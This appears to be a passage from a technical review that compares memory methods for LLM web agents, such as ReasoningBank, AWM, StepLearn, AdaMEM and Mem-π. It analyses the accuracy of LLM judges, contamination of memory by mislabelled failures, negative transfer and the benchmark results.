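ReasoningBank doesn't merge, revise or delete items. ExpeL's voting could remove a bad rule from its list, but a bad item in ReasoningBank stays until the end of the run. If ten attempts lead to the same lesson, the bank holds ten versions of it. Two items can also contradict each other, though the agent sees both only if they came from the same attempt.

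Ouyang and colleagues chose this simple design because they wanted to know whether the content of the items makes a difference, and a complex system for searching or tidying the bank would have made any gain harder to attribute. For the same reason, they rebuilt Synapse and AWM with the same search and append-only storage, so that the three methods differ only in what they extract from an attempt. They expect that merging and forgetting items could improve the results further.

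The design makes the comparison of content cleaner, but it also changes the methods being compared. AWM originally put all of a website's workflows in the prompt, without any search. A result for the rebuilt version is therefore better evidence about workflows as a type of record than about AWM as Wang and colleagues designed it.

### The first-purchase question

In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, a user asks, "What is the date when I made my first purchase on this site?" The agent without memory went to the customer's account page, looked only at the "Recent Orders" table, and answered with the date of the most recent purchase instead of the first.

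The agent with memory had retrieved hints from an earlier, related task, which led it to look through the full purchase history. There it found the earliest order and gave the correct date. In a trajectory excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues include in their comparison of memory types, the agent notes that the orders are "sorted newest first" and that it needs the oldest.

The two attempts came from separate runs, so the agent with memory did not learn from the other agent's mistake. Since tasks don't repeat, the hints must have come from another question, presumably also about the customer's orders. The method is meant for this kind of transfer between similar tasks.

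If an agent with a memory bank had made the same mistake, the loop should have dealt with it as follows:

1. The judge sees a request for the first purchase, a visit to a page with a table of recent orders, and an answer taken from that table. Since the instructions require it to consider whether the agent did enough, it should label the attempt a failure.
2. The second prompt leads the model to explain the failure and write an item such as "Use the complete history".
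3. The item joins the bank alongside the first-purchase request.
4. Later, the user asks "When was the last time I bought shampoo". If the first-purchase request is the most similar one in the bank, the agent receives the item, considers whether to use it, and opens the full order list.

Every later stage depends on the judge's verdict. If the judge accepted the wrong date, the model would receive the success prompt and be asked to explain why the attempt worked. It might then recommend the account page's summary table for quickly answering questions about past orders. The next agent with a similar question would receive that advice in the same format as a good item, and it would look just as reliable.

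The published case is also only one pair of attempts, selected to illustrate a benefit. The agent ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its behaviour varies between runs, and an agent without memory could have opened the full list on another try. The case is good evidence of how an item can help, but measuring how often items help requires success rates over many tasks.

### One strategy at four points in the stream

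Ouyang and colleagues also argue that the items become more sophisticated as the agent works through a stream of tasks. As an example, they follow a strategy titled "User-Specific Information Navigation" through four stages. The table paraphrases the advice at each stage, based on the wording in their illustration.

| Stage | Advice |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Click "Next Page", a page number or "Load More" |
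| Self-reflection | Check an element's current identifier again before clicking it |
| Adaptive check | Use any search or filter before scanning the page, and make sure the results are complete |
| Combined strategy | Regularly compare the current view with the task's requirements, and if they don't match, reconsider options such as search filters |

The first version is a routine for clicking. It also includes the labels of links, so the model didn't strictly follow the rule about literal text. The second addresses the common mistake of reusing an element's identifying number after the page has changed, when that number may point to the wrong link. The third is about whether the agent has all the relevant data. The fourth advises the agent to keep checking its progress against the request, which would apply to almost any task. Ouyang and colleagues call this behaviour emergent and compare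 it to the way agents develop during reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its weights in response to rewards.

The program never edits an item, so the four versions that the paper describes as one evolving item must be separate items, written after different tasks. The first would have stayed in the bank after the fourth was added, and an agent whose request most resembled the earliest task would still receive the clicking routine.

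Older items can still influence newer ones. The agent has to discuss the retrieved items at each step, and its thoughts become part of the trajectory that the model reads when it writes new items. If an agent follows advice to click "Next Page" and then finds that it has missed a filter, the trajectory contains both the old advice and the reason it wasn't enough. The model can then write an improved version. This matches Ouyang and colleagues' explanation that the agent uses its early items while working and distils the resulting attempts into more advanced ones.

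This example shows that such a sequence can occur, but not that sequences like it are common or that items generally become more abstract over time. A person picked it from a bank that could hold hundreds of items. With that many to choose from, someone could probably find four on a similar theme that happen to progress from simple to sophisticated, even if there were no overall trend.

It is also unclear how much of the progress came from experience. The model is instructed to write general advice from the first task, and a language model can write a sentence about comparing results with requirements without having browsed a shop. The four versions could differ simply because different tasks preceded them, or because sampling at a high temperature added randomness.

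The last version isn't necessarily the most useful, either. For the first-purchase question, the original advice to click "Next Page" would take the agent closer to the right order than a general reminder to check the view against the task. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure whether agents did better with later versions than with earlier ones.

A stronger test would have people rate how general each item in a bank is, without knowing when the model wrote it, and see whether the ratings rise over the stream. Researchers could also test whether the older items cause the change by having an agent without memory attempt the later tasks and having the model write items from those attempts. If these items were as sophisticated as the ones written with memory, the accumulated memory would not explain the change.

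## How does the agent know whether an attempt succeeded?

An agent working for a real user has no benchmark checker to determine whether it succeeded. ReasoningBank, AWM and Agent Skill Induction instead use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a record of the attempt and judges the outcome. A bad judge can therefore damage the memory in all three systems.

Judging a failed attempt a success can turn its mistake into advice, as in the first-purchase example. Rejecting a good attempt also does harm, because the model then has to find a mistake where there was none and might warn later agents against paging through the full order list.

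Still, the share of wrong verdicts is only a rough guide to the share of bad advice. An agent that opens the full order list but misreads a date fails the task, yet a lesson about how to reach the list would be true. Wrong lessons can also come from unclear tasks or from right answers reached for the wrong reasons.

### How often the judge was right in the original tests

Ouyang and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, agreed with the checker on 72.7% of the 187 shop tasks, which leaves about 51 wrong labels. The agent with memory completes about half of these tasks, so guessing would match the checker about 50% of the time.

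Ouyang and colleagues then tested how much the judge's errors matter by replacing it with simulated judges. A simulated judge with 90% accuracy takes the checker's label and flips it 10% of the time, so 100% accuracy means always matching the checker and 50% is a coin toss. The agent's success rate was similar for accuracies from 70% to 90% and highest at 100%, and they conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to noise in the verdicts. They also tested the coin toss but don't discuss the result, so their conclusion covers only judges with at least 70% accuracy.

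Simulated errors are probably also milder than real ones. Random flips are unrelated to the task, whereas a real judge is likely to repeat the same mistake. If it accepts answers taken from a summary table, it may do so for every question about past orders. When the next such question arrives, the program retrieves items from those same tasks.

The judge's verdicts also matter for ReasoningBank's claim that it learns from failures. Ouyang and colleagues tested three memory methods on the shop tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, first storing only successful attempts and then storing both successful and failed ones. Without memory, the agent completed 39.0% of the tasks.

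| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% | +2 |
| AWM | 44.4% | 42.2% | −4 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% | +6 |

The pattern makes sense because a sentence of advice can describe a mistake, while a workflow or a whole trajectory only gives the agent something to copy.

But the differences are small. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran ReasoningBank three times on the same 187 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, and it completed 83, 84 and 88 of them. A gain of six tasks is only slightly larger than the five-task spread between those runs. The version that learned only from successes still completed 14 more tasks than the agent without memory, so most of ReasoningBank's advantage did not depend on learning from failures.

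Part of the gain from storing failures could also come from a larger bank rather than from lessons about mistakes. A bank without failures has fewer entries, so the nearest past task will often be less similar to the new one. Storing failed attempts under the success prompt would help separate the two explanations.

### What an audit found in the memory

Hajimiri and colleagues mainly compared memory methods with an agent that uses the same number of tokens on extra steps, but they also compared the judge's verdicts with those of the benchmark's checker. On the shop tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the two disagreed almost half the time.

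The judge accepted 96 of the 187 attempts, and 52.9% of those had failed. It rejected the other 91, and 40.7% of those had succeeded. That makes roughly 45 correct acceptances and 54 correct rejections:

(45 + 54) / 187 ≈ 53%

The same arithmetic gives the judge's agreement with the checker in the other tests. The last column shows how often a judge that always answered "failure" would match the checker.

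| Model and site | Accepted | Accepted but failed | Rejected but succeeded | Agreement | Always "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, shop | 96 of 187 | 52.9% | 40.7% | 53% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, forum | 32 of 106 | 30.2% | 25.3% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, admin panel | 86 of 182 | 42.6% | 40.4% | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 67 of 187 | 59.5% | 18.4% | 67% | 74% |
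| GPT-5.4-mini, forum | 20 of 106 | 60.0% | 17.4% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, admin panel | 62 of 182 | 48.1% | 25.2% | 67% | 66% |

When most attempts fail, a judge's agreement with the true outcomes can be misleading on its own. On the shop tasks, GPT-5.4-mini agreed less often than a judge that always answers "failure", but its verdicts were still informative, because it accepted about 55% of the successful attempts and 29% of the failed ones. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 55% of the successful attempts and 48% of the failed ones, so its verdicts were almost uninformative. This is near the coin toss in Ouyang and colleagues' simulation and well outside the range for which they claim robustness.

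The same judge prompt scored 72.7% in one study and 53% in another. The studies used different models, which may explain some of the gap, though Gemini 3 Flash is the newer of the two and should be the better judge. The judge is also the same model as the agent, so it may accept its own misreadings, and a more capable agent's failures may look more plausible.

The two studies also used different checkers. The code from Ouyang and colleagues includes its own version of WebArena's evaluation, while Hajimiri and colleagues used the standard one in BrowserGym. A stricter checker would count some of the judge's reasonable acceptances as errors. It would also pass fewer attempts that the judge rejects, but there were about 37 of these on the shop tasks, so strictness can't be the whole explanation.

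The last difference is the step limit, which was 10 in the audit and 30 in the original tests. An agent that runs out of steps may already have made the change the user wanted. The checker would pass that attempt, but the judge might reject it because it looks unfinished. This could explain some of the wrong rejections, but neither study tested it. Since ReasoningBank stores every trajectory, researchers could settle the matter by running both models as judges and both checkers on the same set of attempts.

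Gemini 3 Flash mentioned at least one retrieved item in over 95% of its attempts, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in over 75%. The average attempt had 8 to 12 mentions. Hajimiri and colleagues take this as a sign that the items actively steer the agent. But ReasoningBank's prompt tells the agent to discuss each item at every step, including any it decides not to use, which weakens this evidence.

### Failed attempts as workflows and skills

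AWM is supposed to learn only from successes, so when a failed attempt is wrongly judged a success, a failed routine goes into its memory. In the audit, when AWM wrote workflows for the shop, the attempt it had just learned from was a failure 49.5% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 52.3% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini. The figure was about 42% on the admin panel for both models, but only 10.9% and 19.1% on the forum. AWM filters out new workflows that overlap with existing ones, but a wrong workflow that doesn't overlap still gets through.

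When Ouyang and colleagues deliberately added failed attempts to AWM, it solved four fewer shopping tasks but still did better than the agent without memory. As a rough guide, contamination probably hurts AWM, but the harm in that test was limited.

Agent Skill Induction adds a safeguard by replaying the task with each new function before storing it. However, a broken function can pass this check because the agent finishes the task with ordinary clicks after the function runs. The function may change the page but break partway through, and a typical cause is that an element's number has changed since the original attempt. The agent can often recover from this, so the judge evaluates a completed task.

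With Gemini 3 Flash on the shop, the function failed immediately in about 19 of 58 replays, and the judge still passed 69% of those. With GPT-5.4-mini, it failed in 32 of 44 replays, and the judge passed 54% of those. So about 23% of the functions tested with Gemini, and 39% of those tested with GPT, broke during the test but still passed. Other functions worked but were of little use afterward. One that filled in refund requests always gave the reason as "It broke after just three days of use".

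How many wrong lessons can a memory absorb before it does more harm than good? *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels agents' failed attempts so that they can serve as training data, gives a simple condition that carries over. Let p be the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, G the average gain from a lesson based on a real success, and H the average harm from a lesson based on a failure. The expected effect of a lesson is

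p × G − (1 − p) × H

which is positive when H is less than p / (1 − p) times G. For Gemini 3 Flash on the shop, p is 0.471, so the average wrong lesson has to do less than 0.89 times as much harm as the average right one does good. On the forum, p is 0.698 and the limit rises to 2.3 times. This covers only the lessons written after an acceptance, and nobody in these studies measured G or H. But it does suggest why a memory might help on one site and hurt on another, even with the same judge.

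### Can a judge confirm what it did not see?

Hajimiri and colleagues argue that better models won't solve the problem. The judge gets the agent's reasoning, its reply and sometimes the final page, but not the pages in between, so it can't tell whether the agent read a price on a page or made it up. They add that showing the judge every page would take hundreds of thousands of tokens for a ten-step task on a content-heavy site, and that the judging would cost more than the attempt.

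The argument is right about some tasks. If a user asks which of three products is cheapest and the agent opens each one in turn, the final page shows only the last price, so the judge has to trust the agent's notes for the other two. For the first-purchase question, though, the final page is enough. Its table is headed "Recent Orders", so a careful judge could see that it doesn't support an answer about the first order.

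Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested the effect of missing evidence on a simulated support desk, inserting faults into correct runs so that the true label of all 400 runs was known. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults. Its input was identical for the correct runs, so it flagged those equally often and could not tell the two apart. When the same model had to check each step, it caught every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

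This supports the claim that a judge can't make up for missing evidence, and shows that a fairly small model can do well once it has the evidence. Steps at a support desk are much shorter than web pages, so the result may not fully apply to browsing.

The argument that complete checking would use too many tokens is weaker. An agent's own token count already includes every page it visits. In the audit, ReasoningBank's agent with Gemini 3 Flash read an average of 37,000 tokens per task on the shop and 97,000 on the admin panel, including instructions that it reread at every step. A judge that read every page once would need about that much or less. Complete checking would therefore roughly double the tokens used in a typical attempt, which is a large but feasible increase.

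Missing pages also can't explain the gap between 72.7% and 53%, since Ouyang and colleagues' judge worked from the same partial record.

A judge can use more than the final page without reading the full record, which saves tokens. The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), which filters attempts for use as training data, receives the page address, action and reasoning at each step, along with the final page and the first and last screenshots. An address is only a few tokens long, but it could prove that the agent reached the last page of the order list. The judge must also assess side effects, loops and efficiency before success, so that it considers possible problems first.

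Under the judge prompt for customer-service tasks in *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026), the model must ignore the agent's claims that it has finished and cite the tool results that prove success or failure. A similar prompt for web tasks could require a quotation from a page.

The check can also happen when the lessons are written. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), the model that writes lessons must first list the agent's key decisions and, after a success, cite later events that show each decision was necessary. It works from a trajectory that includes observations, which ReasoningBank's writer doesn't get. Having to cite evidence should make it harder for the model to explain a success that never happened, though it can still misread the evidence.

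### Trying a lesson before trusting it

All of these remedies are meant to judge more accurately the attempt that produced the lesson. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, instead test the lesson on later tasks. Their method, StepLearn, lets the agent use a new lesson immediately but keeps it out of long-term memory until its predictions have held up on those tasks. They call this prequential learning, a term that combines "predictive" and "sequential".

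StepLearn writes lessons during the attempt. After each action, ordinary code checks whether something informative happened, such as a new page, an error or two steps without progress. If so, a small language model proposes at most one lesson, which must state when it applies, what to do, and what should happen as a result. The last part has to use fields that a program can check. One lesson from a question about a customer's orders looked like this:

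- **Condition:** the agent is on a shop homepage or list page and wants the customer's account.
- **Policy:** click the account link.
- **Expected effect:** the page address changes and the agent makes progress towards its goal.
- **Evidence of failure:** the site reports an error.

The program keeps two copies. The agent can use the first from the next step until the attempt ends. The second becomes a candidate that is hidden from the agent, so the agent can't make its prediction come true by following its advice. During later tasks, whenever the agent chooses an action that fits the candidate's site and action type, the program records the candidate's prediction before carrying out the action. It then compares the prediction with the result and counts the result as support, a contradiction or unresolved.

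Attempts that helped to create a lesson don't count, and each later attempt can count only once. If n is the number of later attempts with a clear result and n⁺ the number that support the lesson, the program promotes it when

n⁺ ≥ 2 and n⁺ ≥ 0.67 × n

Two supporting results out of two are enough to promote a candidate lesson, as are three out of four. A candidate is rejected once it has at least two contradicting results and these outnumber the supporting ones. A promoted lesson can be demoted later if the attempts that use it keep going badly. The lesson about the account link was promoted, and agents later reported using it in at least eight attempts.

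This check is narrower than testing whether a lesson leads to right answers. Clicking the account link changes the page even for an agent that is about to misread the "Recent Orders" table. To detect the mistaken belief that the table is complete, the program needs to know how the whole task turned out. StepLearn gets this from the environment's reward at the end of an attempt, when the environment provides one. Ouyang and colleagues' agent never sees that reward, so StepLearn doesn't show how to learn without a judge or a checker.

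Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 155 WebArena-Lite tasks. The agent attempted all the tasks five times, keeping its memory between rounds, and the scores are averages over the rounds. EvoTest, the strongest of the earlier methods they tested, revises the agent's whole configuration between attempts.

| Method | GPT-5-mini, all sites | GPT-5-mini, shop | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, all sites | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, shop |
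|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 46.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| AWM | 49.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% |
| EvoTest | 55.6% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 59.1% |
| StepLearn | 59.9% | 51.1% | 57.8% | 49.3% |

These scores are hard to compare with results from a single pass because the tasks repeat, but the first round is closer to a normal stream. In that round, StepLearn scored 58.7% with GPT-5-mini, 3.2 points above EvoTest, and 54.8% with Qwen, 0.7 points below it. Its largest lead on any one site was on the forum with Qwen, where it averaged 80.0% over the five rounds and EvoTest averaged 62.1%. On the shop, it trailed EvoTest with both models. The calls that write lessons made up 5.5% of the cost with GPT-5-mini.

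The experiments don't isolate the value of waiting before trusting a lesson. No version of StepLearn skips the promotion rule, and its agent also sees up to two successful past attempts as examples. Success fell by 3.3 points with GPT-5-mini and 8.0 with Qwen when lessons were written only after each attempt, by 3.1 and 6.6 when the agent couldn't use them immediately, and by 2.9 and 5.8 when the program stopped removing or downgrading lessons that proved unhelpful. Only the third change concerns the long-term reliability of lessons, and it tests removing bad ones after promotion. Zhao and colleagues also didn't compare StepLearn with ReasoningBank, which adds every lesson to the bank immediately and never removes any.

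## How is a stored item found and fitted to a new task?

ReasoningBank finds the past task whose request embedding is most similar to the new one's and keeps that task's items in the agent's prompt until the attempt ends. The choice doesn't depend on which page the agent is on, and the program doesn't adapt the items to the new request. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that later versions could use a controller that splits a request into parts, looks up advice for each part, and takes into account how recent and how costly each record is.

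### How many past tasks to show

Ouyang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shop tasks, varying the number of past tasks whose items the agent receives. Each past task has at most three items, so using four past tasks puts up to 12 items in the prompt.

| Past tasks shown | Items in the prompt, at most | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.0% | 73 |
| 1 | 3 | 49.7% | 93 |
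| 2 | 6 | 46.0% | 86 |
| 3 | 9 | 45.5% | 85 |
| 4 | 12 | 44.4% | 83 |

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicts and noise, and this design makes both likely. Each additional task retrieved is less similar to the request than the one before, so its items are less likely to be relevant, especially early in the stream, when the bank has few entries. Items from different attempts can also contradict each other, because nothing reconciles them. Since the agent has to discuss every item at every step, 12 items take up a good part of its reasoning.

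The gap between one past task and two is only seven completed tasks, though, and the later drops are one or two each. In Hajimiri and colleagues' repeated runs on the same 187 tasks, ReasoningBank's totals differed by up to five with Gemini 3 Flash and by up to 14 with GPT-5.4-mini. The table is therefore good evidence that one past task works better than none, but only weak evidence that it works better than two.

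Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMEM*, found the opposite trend in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. When they raised the number of past attempts from one to 16, ReasoningBank's success rate rose by 9.5 points, while that of Synapse, which shows whole trajectories, fell from 52.1% to 47.8%. The memory held 1,596 successful attempts before the first task began, and ALFWorld has only six types of chore, so even the sixteenth match probably came from the same type. An agent working through the shop tasks from an empty bank has far fewer close matches. The best number to retrieve probably depends on how many relevant records the bank holds, and extra entries seem to do less harm when they are short advice than when they are long trajectories.

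### When similar requests need different advice

Hajimiri and colleagues describe an AWM agent that was asked to buy the highest-rated product in the "Ceiling Light" category with a budget above $1,000. The agent followed a stored workflow for buying the highest-rated product, which was to sort the list and click the top result. It bought the wrong lamp because the workflow didn't cover ties in the ratings or the budget. An agent without memory also sorted the list, but then compared ratings and prices and bought the right one.

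The two requests share most of their words, but the few that differ determine the answer. An embedding turns the whole request into one point, and a short condition such as a budget may barely move that point.

In the same set of examples, an agent using ReasoningBank had to list the five best-selling products of 2023 and retrieved an item about handling ties in rankings. The item led it to concentrate on breaking ties, and it got the fourth and fifth products wrong, while the agent without memory read the same report and listed all five correctly. Advice about ties would have helped the agent buying the lamp. Hajimiri and colleagues chose both cases, each from a single run, to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how common such failures are.

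Hajimiri and colleagues also worry that an item that is too general or slightly irrelevant will influence the agent more than the current page does. The agent might then take extra steps, make needless checks or stop too early. In ReasoningBank's attempts, the agent mentions memory items 8 to 12 times per task, but this is little evidence of the problem because the prompt requires such comments.

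With Gemini 3 Flash on the shop, ReasoningBank's agent wrote about 1,100 tokens per task, while the agent without memory wrote about 500, even though it could take up to 15 steps. Some of that difference may come from the agents' different prompts, but much of it is presumably discussion of the items. Keeping the items but removing the instruction to discuss them would test this directly.

### Why memory makes some tasks worse

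Negative transfer occurs when a lesson worsens performance on a new task. *Memory Transfer Learning* looks at coding tasks that an agent solved without memory but failed with it, and finds three causes of the failures.

- The agent retrieves a record that resembles the task on the surface but has a different structure. It then starts from wrong assumptions.
- Advice about checking one's work gives the agent false confidence. It runs superficial checks of its own, passes them, and misses what the task actually specified.
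- The agent applies a good habit where it doesn't belong, and the habit overrides a requirement of the new task.

In one published case, an agent applied an R file-writing routine to a C++ task. In another, it used advice about careful validation to justify a shortcut.

Web agents can fail in the same ways. The ceiling-light workflow was a good habit that overrode a condition in the request, and the item about ties resembled the best-seller task only on the surface. An agent would show false confidence if it followed advice to double-check its answer, found its date for the first purchase in the "Recent Orders" table again, and took that as confirmation, even though the table may leave out older orders.

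Two possible remedies are to choose records more carefully and to rewrite them for the new task. *Memory Transfer Learning* tests both on three coding benchmarks, using lessons from other benchmarks. A language model either picked the three most helpful lessons from the 20 nearest or rewrote the retrieved lessons to suit the task. Neither remedy beat plain embedding similarity, which averaged 0.630, compared with 0.608 for rewriting, 0.598 for careful choosing, and 0.584 without memory. The gap between rewriting and plain similarity is small (one task in a hundred on two of the benchmarks). The paper's explanation is that it is hard to predict, at the start of a task with many steps, what knowledge the agent will need.

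Three other designs from 2026 try to fit advice to the task in different ways, and all three report gains.

### Rewriting a past attempt as a note

In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) store whole trajectories but don't show them to the agent. Instead, a language model reads the chosen trajectory, the new request and the first page, then writes a short note for that one task. They call this method query-conditioned reuse.

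The note has four fields: the part of the procedure that still applies, the values the agent must find again, the conditions under which to use the note, and a check to make before finishing. Suppose the memory holds the successful first-purchase attempt from the shop, with its answer of 3/2/22, and a different customer asks the same question. The note might read:

```
Workflow: open the full order list, go to the end with the oldest
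orders, and read the date of the oldest one.
Find again: the link to the last page, and the date itself.
Applies if: the list shows every order. Otherwise ignore this note.
Check: no other page has an older order.
```

The old date isn't in the note, so the agent can't copy it. The third field, unlike a raw trajectory, contains explicit permission for the agent to ignore the past attempt.

Choosing the trajectory takes two stages. An embedding search returns five candidates, and then a language model reads a short description of each and picks one. The agent completed 62.3% of tasks with the model's choice, compared with 56.1% when it always used the nearest trajectory and 44.8% when it used a random one of the five.

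Li and colleagues built their test to isolate what happens after retrieval. They collected 623 attempts from WebArena, WorkArena and AppWorld (a set of simulated everyday apps) that each environment's own checker confirmed as successful. From each attempt they created up to four new tasks, 2,391 in total, that need the same procedure with different details, such as another user, date or file. They used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, throughout and gave every memory condition the same chosen trajectory.

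| What the agent received | WebArena | WorkArena | AppWorld | API calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.5% | 36.6% | 47.1% | 24.6 | 15,200 |
| A general summary of the attempt | 40.2% | 45.9% | 57.6% | 20.8 | 8,100 |
| The whole trajectory | 43.8% | 49.6% | 61.4% | 21.9 | 18,400 |
| A note for the new task | 54.7% | 60.4% | 71.8% | 16.7 | 9,400 |

The general summary was about as long as the note, but the model wrote it before the new request arrived. The gap between the two, about 14 points on each benchmark, is therefore a fairly clean measure of how much it helps to know the new task when writing the advice.

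The note's advantage over the alternatives grew as more details changed. When the new task was identical to the old one, the whole trajectory raised the success rate by 26.9 points over no memory, and the note raised it by 29.6. When at least four details changed, or both the main object and the starting state did, the trajectory's gain fell to 2.2 points and the note's to 20.1. Agents used an outdated value in 46.9% of these tasks when given the whole trajectory and in 10.9% when given the note. The length of the past attempt also mattered. When it exceeded 35 actions, the trajectory added 2.9 points and the note 13.2.

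These gains are probably larger than an agent would see on an ordinary stream of tasks. Li and colleagues derived every test task from an attempt in the memory, so the five candidates included a usable one 97.8% of the time. They also kept only the kinds of task that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, where help can make the most difference. And a checker had confirmed every stored attempt, so the memory contained no failures mislabelled as successes, as can happen with an LLM judge.

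The comparison also leaves out ReasoningBank and AWM. In the test, the general summary is most similar to a reasoning item, but it comes from a single successful attempt and has a different format.

The method adds two calls, one to pick the trajectory and one to write the note. According to Li and colleagues' formula, the token counts in the table include the second call but not the first. The counts are also oddly low. An agent without memory used about 620 tokens per call, while Ouyang and colleagues' agent used roughly 5,000 per step. The token savings are best read as ratios within this study.

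Rewriting helped in Li and colleagues' study because the trajectories were full of old names and dates but nearly always contained the right procedure. It did not help in *Memory Transfer Learning*, where the coding agents' lessons were already general and had few outdated details to remove. Those lessons also came from other benchmarks, so often none fitted the task closely. This suggests that rewriting is most useful for concrete records of closely related tasks.

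### Fresh advice in the middle of a task

Unlike query-conditioned reuse, which gives its advice before the first step, AdaMEM can give new advice at any step. Its long-term memory consists of successful trajectories, indexed by step instead of by request. For each step, AdaMEM embeds the agent's situation, including the history so far, and saves the action the agent took and the rest of the trajectory.

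In the cheaper of two modes, Low, the agent always has a current strategy in its prompt, and each step works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action and decides whether the strategy needs refreshing.
2. If not, the program carries out the action.
3. If so, the program drops the proposed action and searches the memory for the moment most like the present one.
4. The model reads what happened next in that past attempt, writes one to three lines of new strategy, and chooses an action again.

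The other mode, High, has no standing strategy. Whenever the agent asks for advice, the model writes some for that step alone and then discards it.

In one published ALFWorld case, the task was to put two bars of soap in the bin. The agent started with a strategy of searching the cabinets and found four of them empty. It judged that strategy outdated, and its new strategy was to check the countertop, where the soap was. It couldn't pick up a second bar while holding the first, so after another refresh, its strategy was to throw away the first bar and come back for the second.

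Zhang and colleagues compared Low mode against no memory, Synapse and ReasoningBank. They left out AWM because they considered the procedures in these benchmarks fixed. The table gives ALFWorld results for rooms that were not in the training tasks. The WebShop score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the purchase matches the request.

| Memory | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | HotpotQA | Tokens per ALFWorld task |
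|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 71.4 | 39.7% | 77,000 |
| ReasoningBank | 51.2% | 68.6 | 40.5% | 81,000 |
| Synapse | 52.2% | 65.4 | 40.4% | 117,000 |
| AdaMEM, Low | 58.2% | 74.2 | 41.1% | 90,000 |

On WebShop, the most relevant of these benchmarks to web agents, ReasoningBank and Synapse both did worse than using no memory. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the timing of retrieval, since a shop's homepage has little to match against. AdaMEM can wait to retrieve until the search results are on the page. The differences on HotpotQA are too small to mean much.

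The table is limited evidence about ReasoningBank. Zhang and colleagues built every memory from the same pool of successful attempts, so their version of ReasoningBank had no lessons from failures. They also filled the memory in advance instead of over a stream of tasks. The agents ran on small models of four and seven billion parameters, and none of the tests used WebArena.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent on ALFWorld, in familiar rooms, with its strategies refreshed at every step. The agent completed 65.5% of tasks when the model wrote the strategies from past attempts, but only 34.8% when it wrote them without seeing any. An agent with no strategies completed 45.2%, so frequent advice without evidence behind it was harmful, at least for a model this small. In one failure, the agent tried to move a knife to a side table before it was standing there. It concluded that "move" was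 the wrong verb and wrote itself a strategy of using "put", which the environment doesn't accept.

Another weakness is that the agent decides when it needs help, and it can misjudge this. One agent looking for a butter knife searched 17 cabinets and seven drawers, decided that the search was incomplete, and kept using the failing strategy.

The overhead depends on the mode. On ALFWorld, Low mode refreshed the strategy at about 12% of steps, used 17% more tokens than no memory, and took 36.8 seconds per step instead of 28.5. High mode asked for advice at 34% of steps and nearly doubled the tokens to 150,000 per task. It completed 54.5% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 54.0% for Low, so the extra tokens made almost no difference there. High mode did better on WebShop, where it scored 76.1.

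Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to write better strategies. At each step they compared the agent's action with and without the strategy, and kept the strategy for training only if the two actions differed and the attempt succeeded. This left about 13,000 strategies for each benchmark. The filter removes strategies that couldn't have helped because they didn't change the action, though a changed action isn't necessarily a better one. Fine-tuning raised the WebShop score from 76.1 to 77.4. For ALFWorld, the paper gives two scores after fine-tuning, 59.8% and 65.5%. The higher one is also the score of the version that refreshes at every step, so it may be an error.

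### A model trained to give hints

In *Mem-π*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace retrieval at the time of use with a separate model of seven billion parameters, trained to hold the lessons in its weights. This model reads the request and the first page, then either writes a short hint for the agent or gives none. The agent's own model stays fixed.

Training has two stages. In the first, the hint model learns to imitate hints that JEF-Hinter wrote from past attempts at the training tasks. In the second, it learns from results through reinforcement learning. For each training task, the agent makes four attempts, one without a hint and three with different hints from the model. The reward R for an attempt with a hint is

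R = success − 0.1 × (hint length / 256)

where success is 1 or 0 and the length is in tokens. An attempt without a hint has no length penalty. The method then computes

Δ = R(no hint) − average R(with hints)

If Δ is positive, the model becomes more likely to decline in similar situations. If it is negative, the model becomes more likely to give a hint, and it also learns to prefer the better hints among the three.

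Suppose each hint has 128 tokens, which lowers its reward by 0.05, and two of the three hints lead to success. The average reward with hints is then about 0.62, and Δ is the reward without a hint minus this average. If the agent fails without a hint, Δ is −0.62 and the model learns to give one. If the agent succeeds without a hint, Δ is 0.38 and the model learns not to give one. If all three attempts with hints and the one without succeed, Δ is 0.05, so the method slightly favours giving no hint.

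Removing the forced attempt without a hint lowered the success rate on WebArena from 43.1% to 38.3%. After the imitation stage, the model nearly always gives a hint by default, so without this attempt it would seldom learn when hints are unnecessary.

The tests used GPT-5.4-mini as the agent on 165 WebArena tasks outside the 647 training tasks. The hint model had trained with a different agent, a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model that did about as well on WebArena without hints (27.9%).

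| WebArena site | No memory | Hints after imitation only | Hints after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 28.4% | 30.6% | 34.6% |
| Admin panel | 14.6% | 17.4% | 42.8% |
| GitLab | 31.2% | 46.8% | 50.2% |
| Forum | 28.8% | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Map | 32.4% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Average of the sites | 27.1% | 35.0% | 43.1% |

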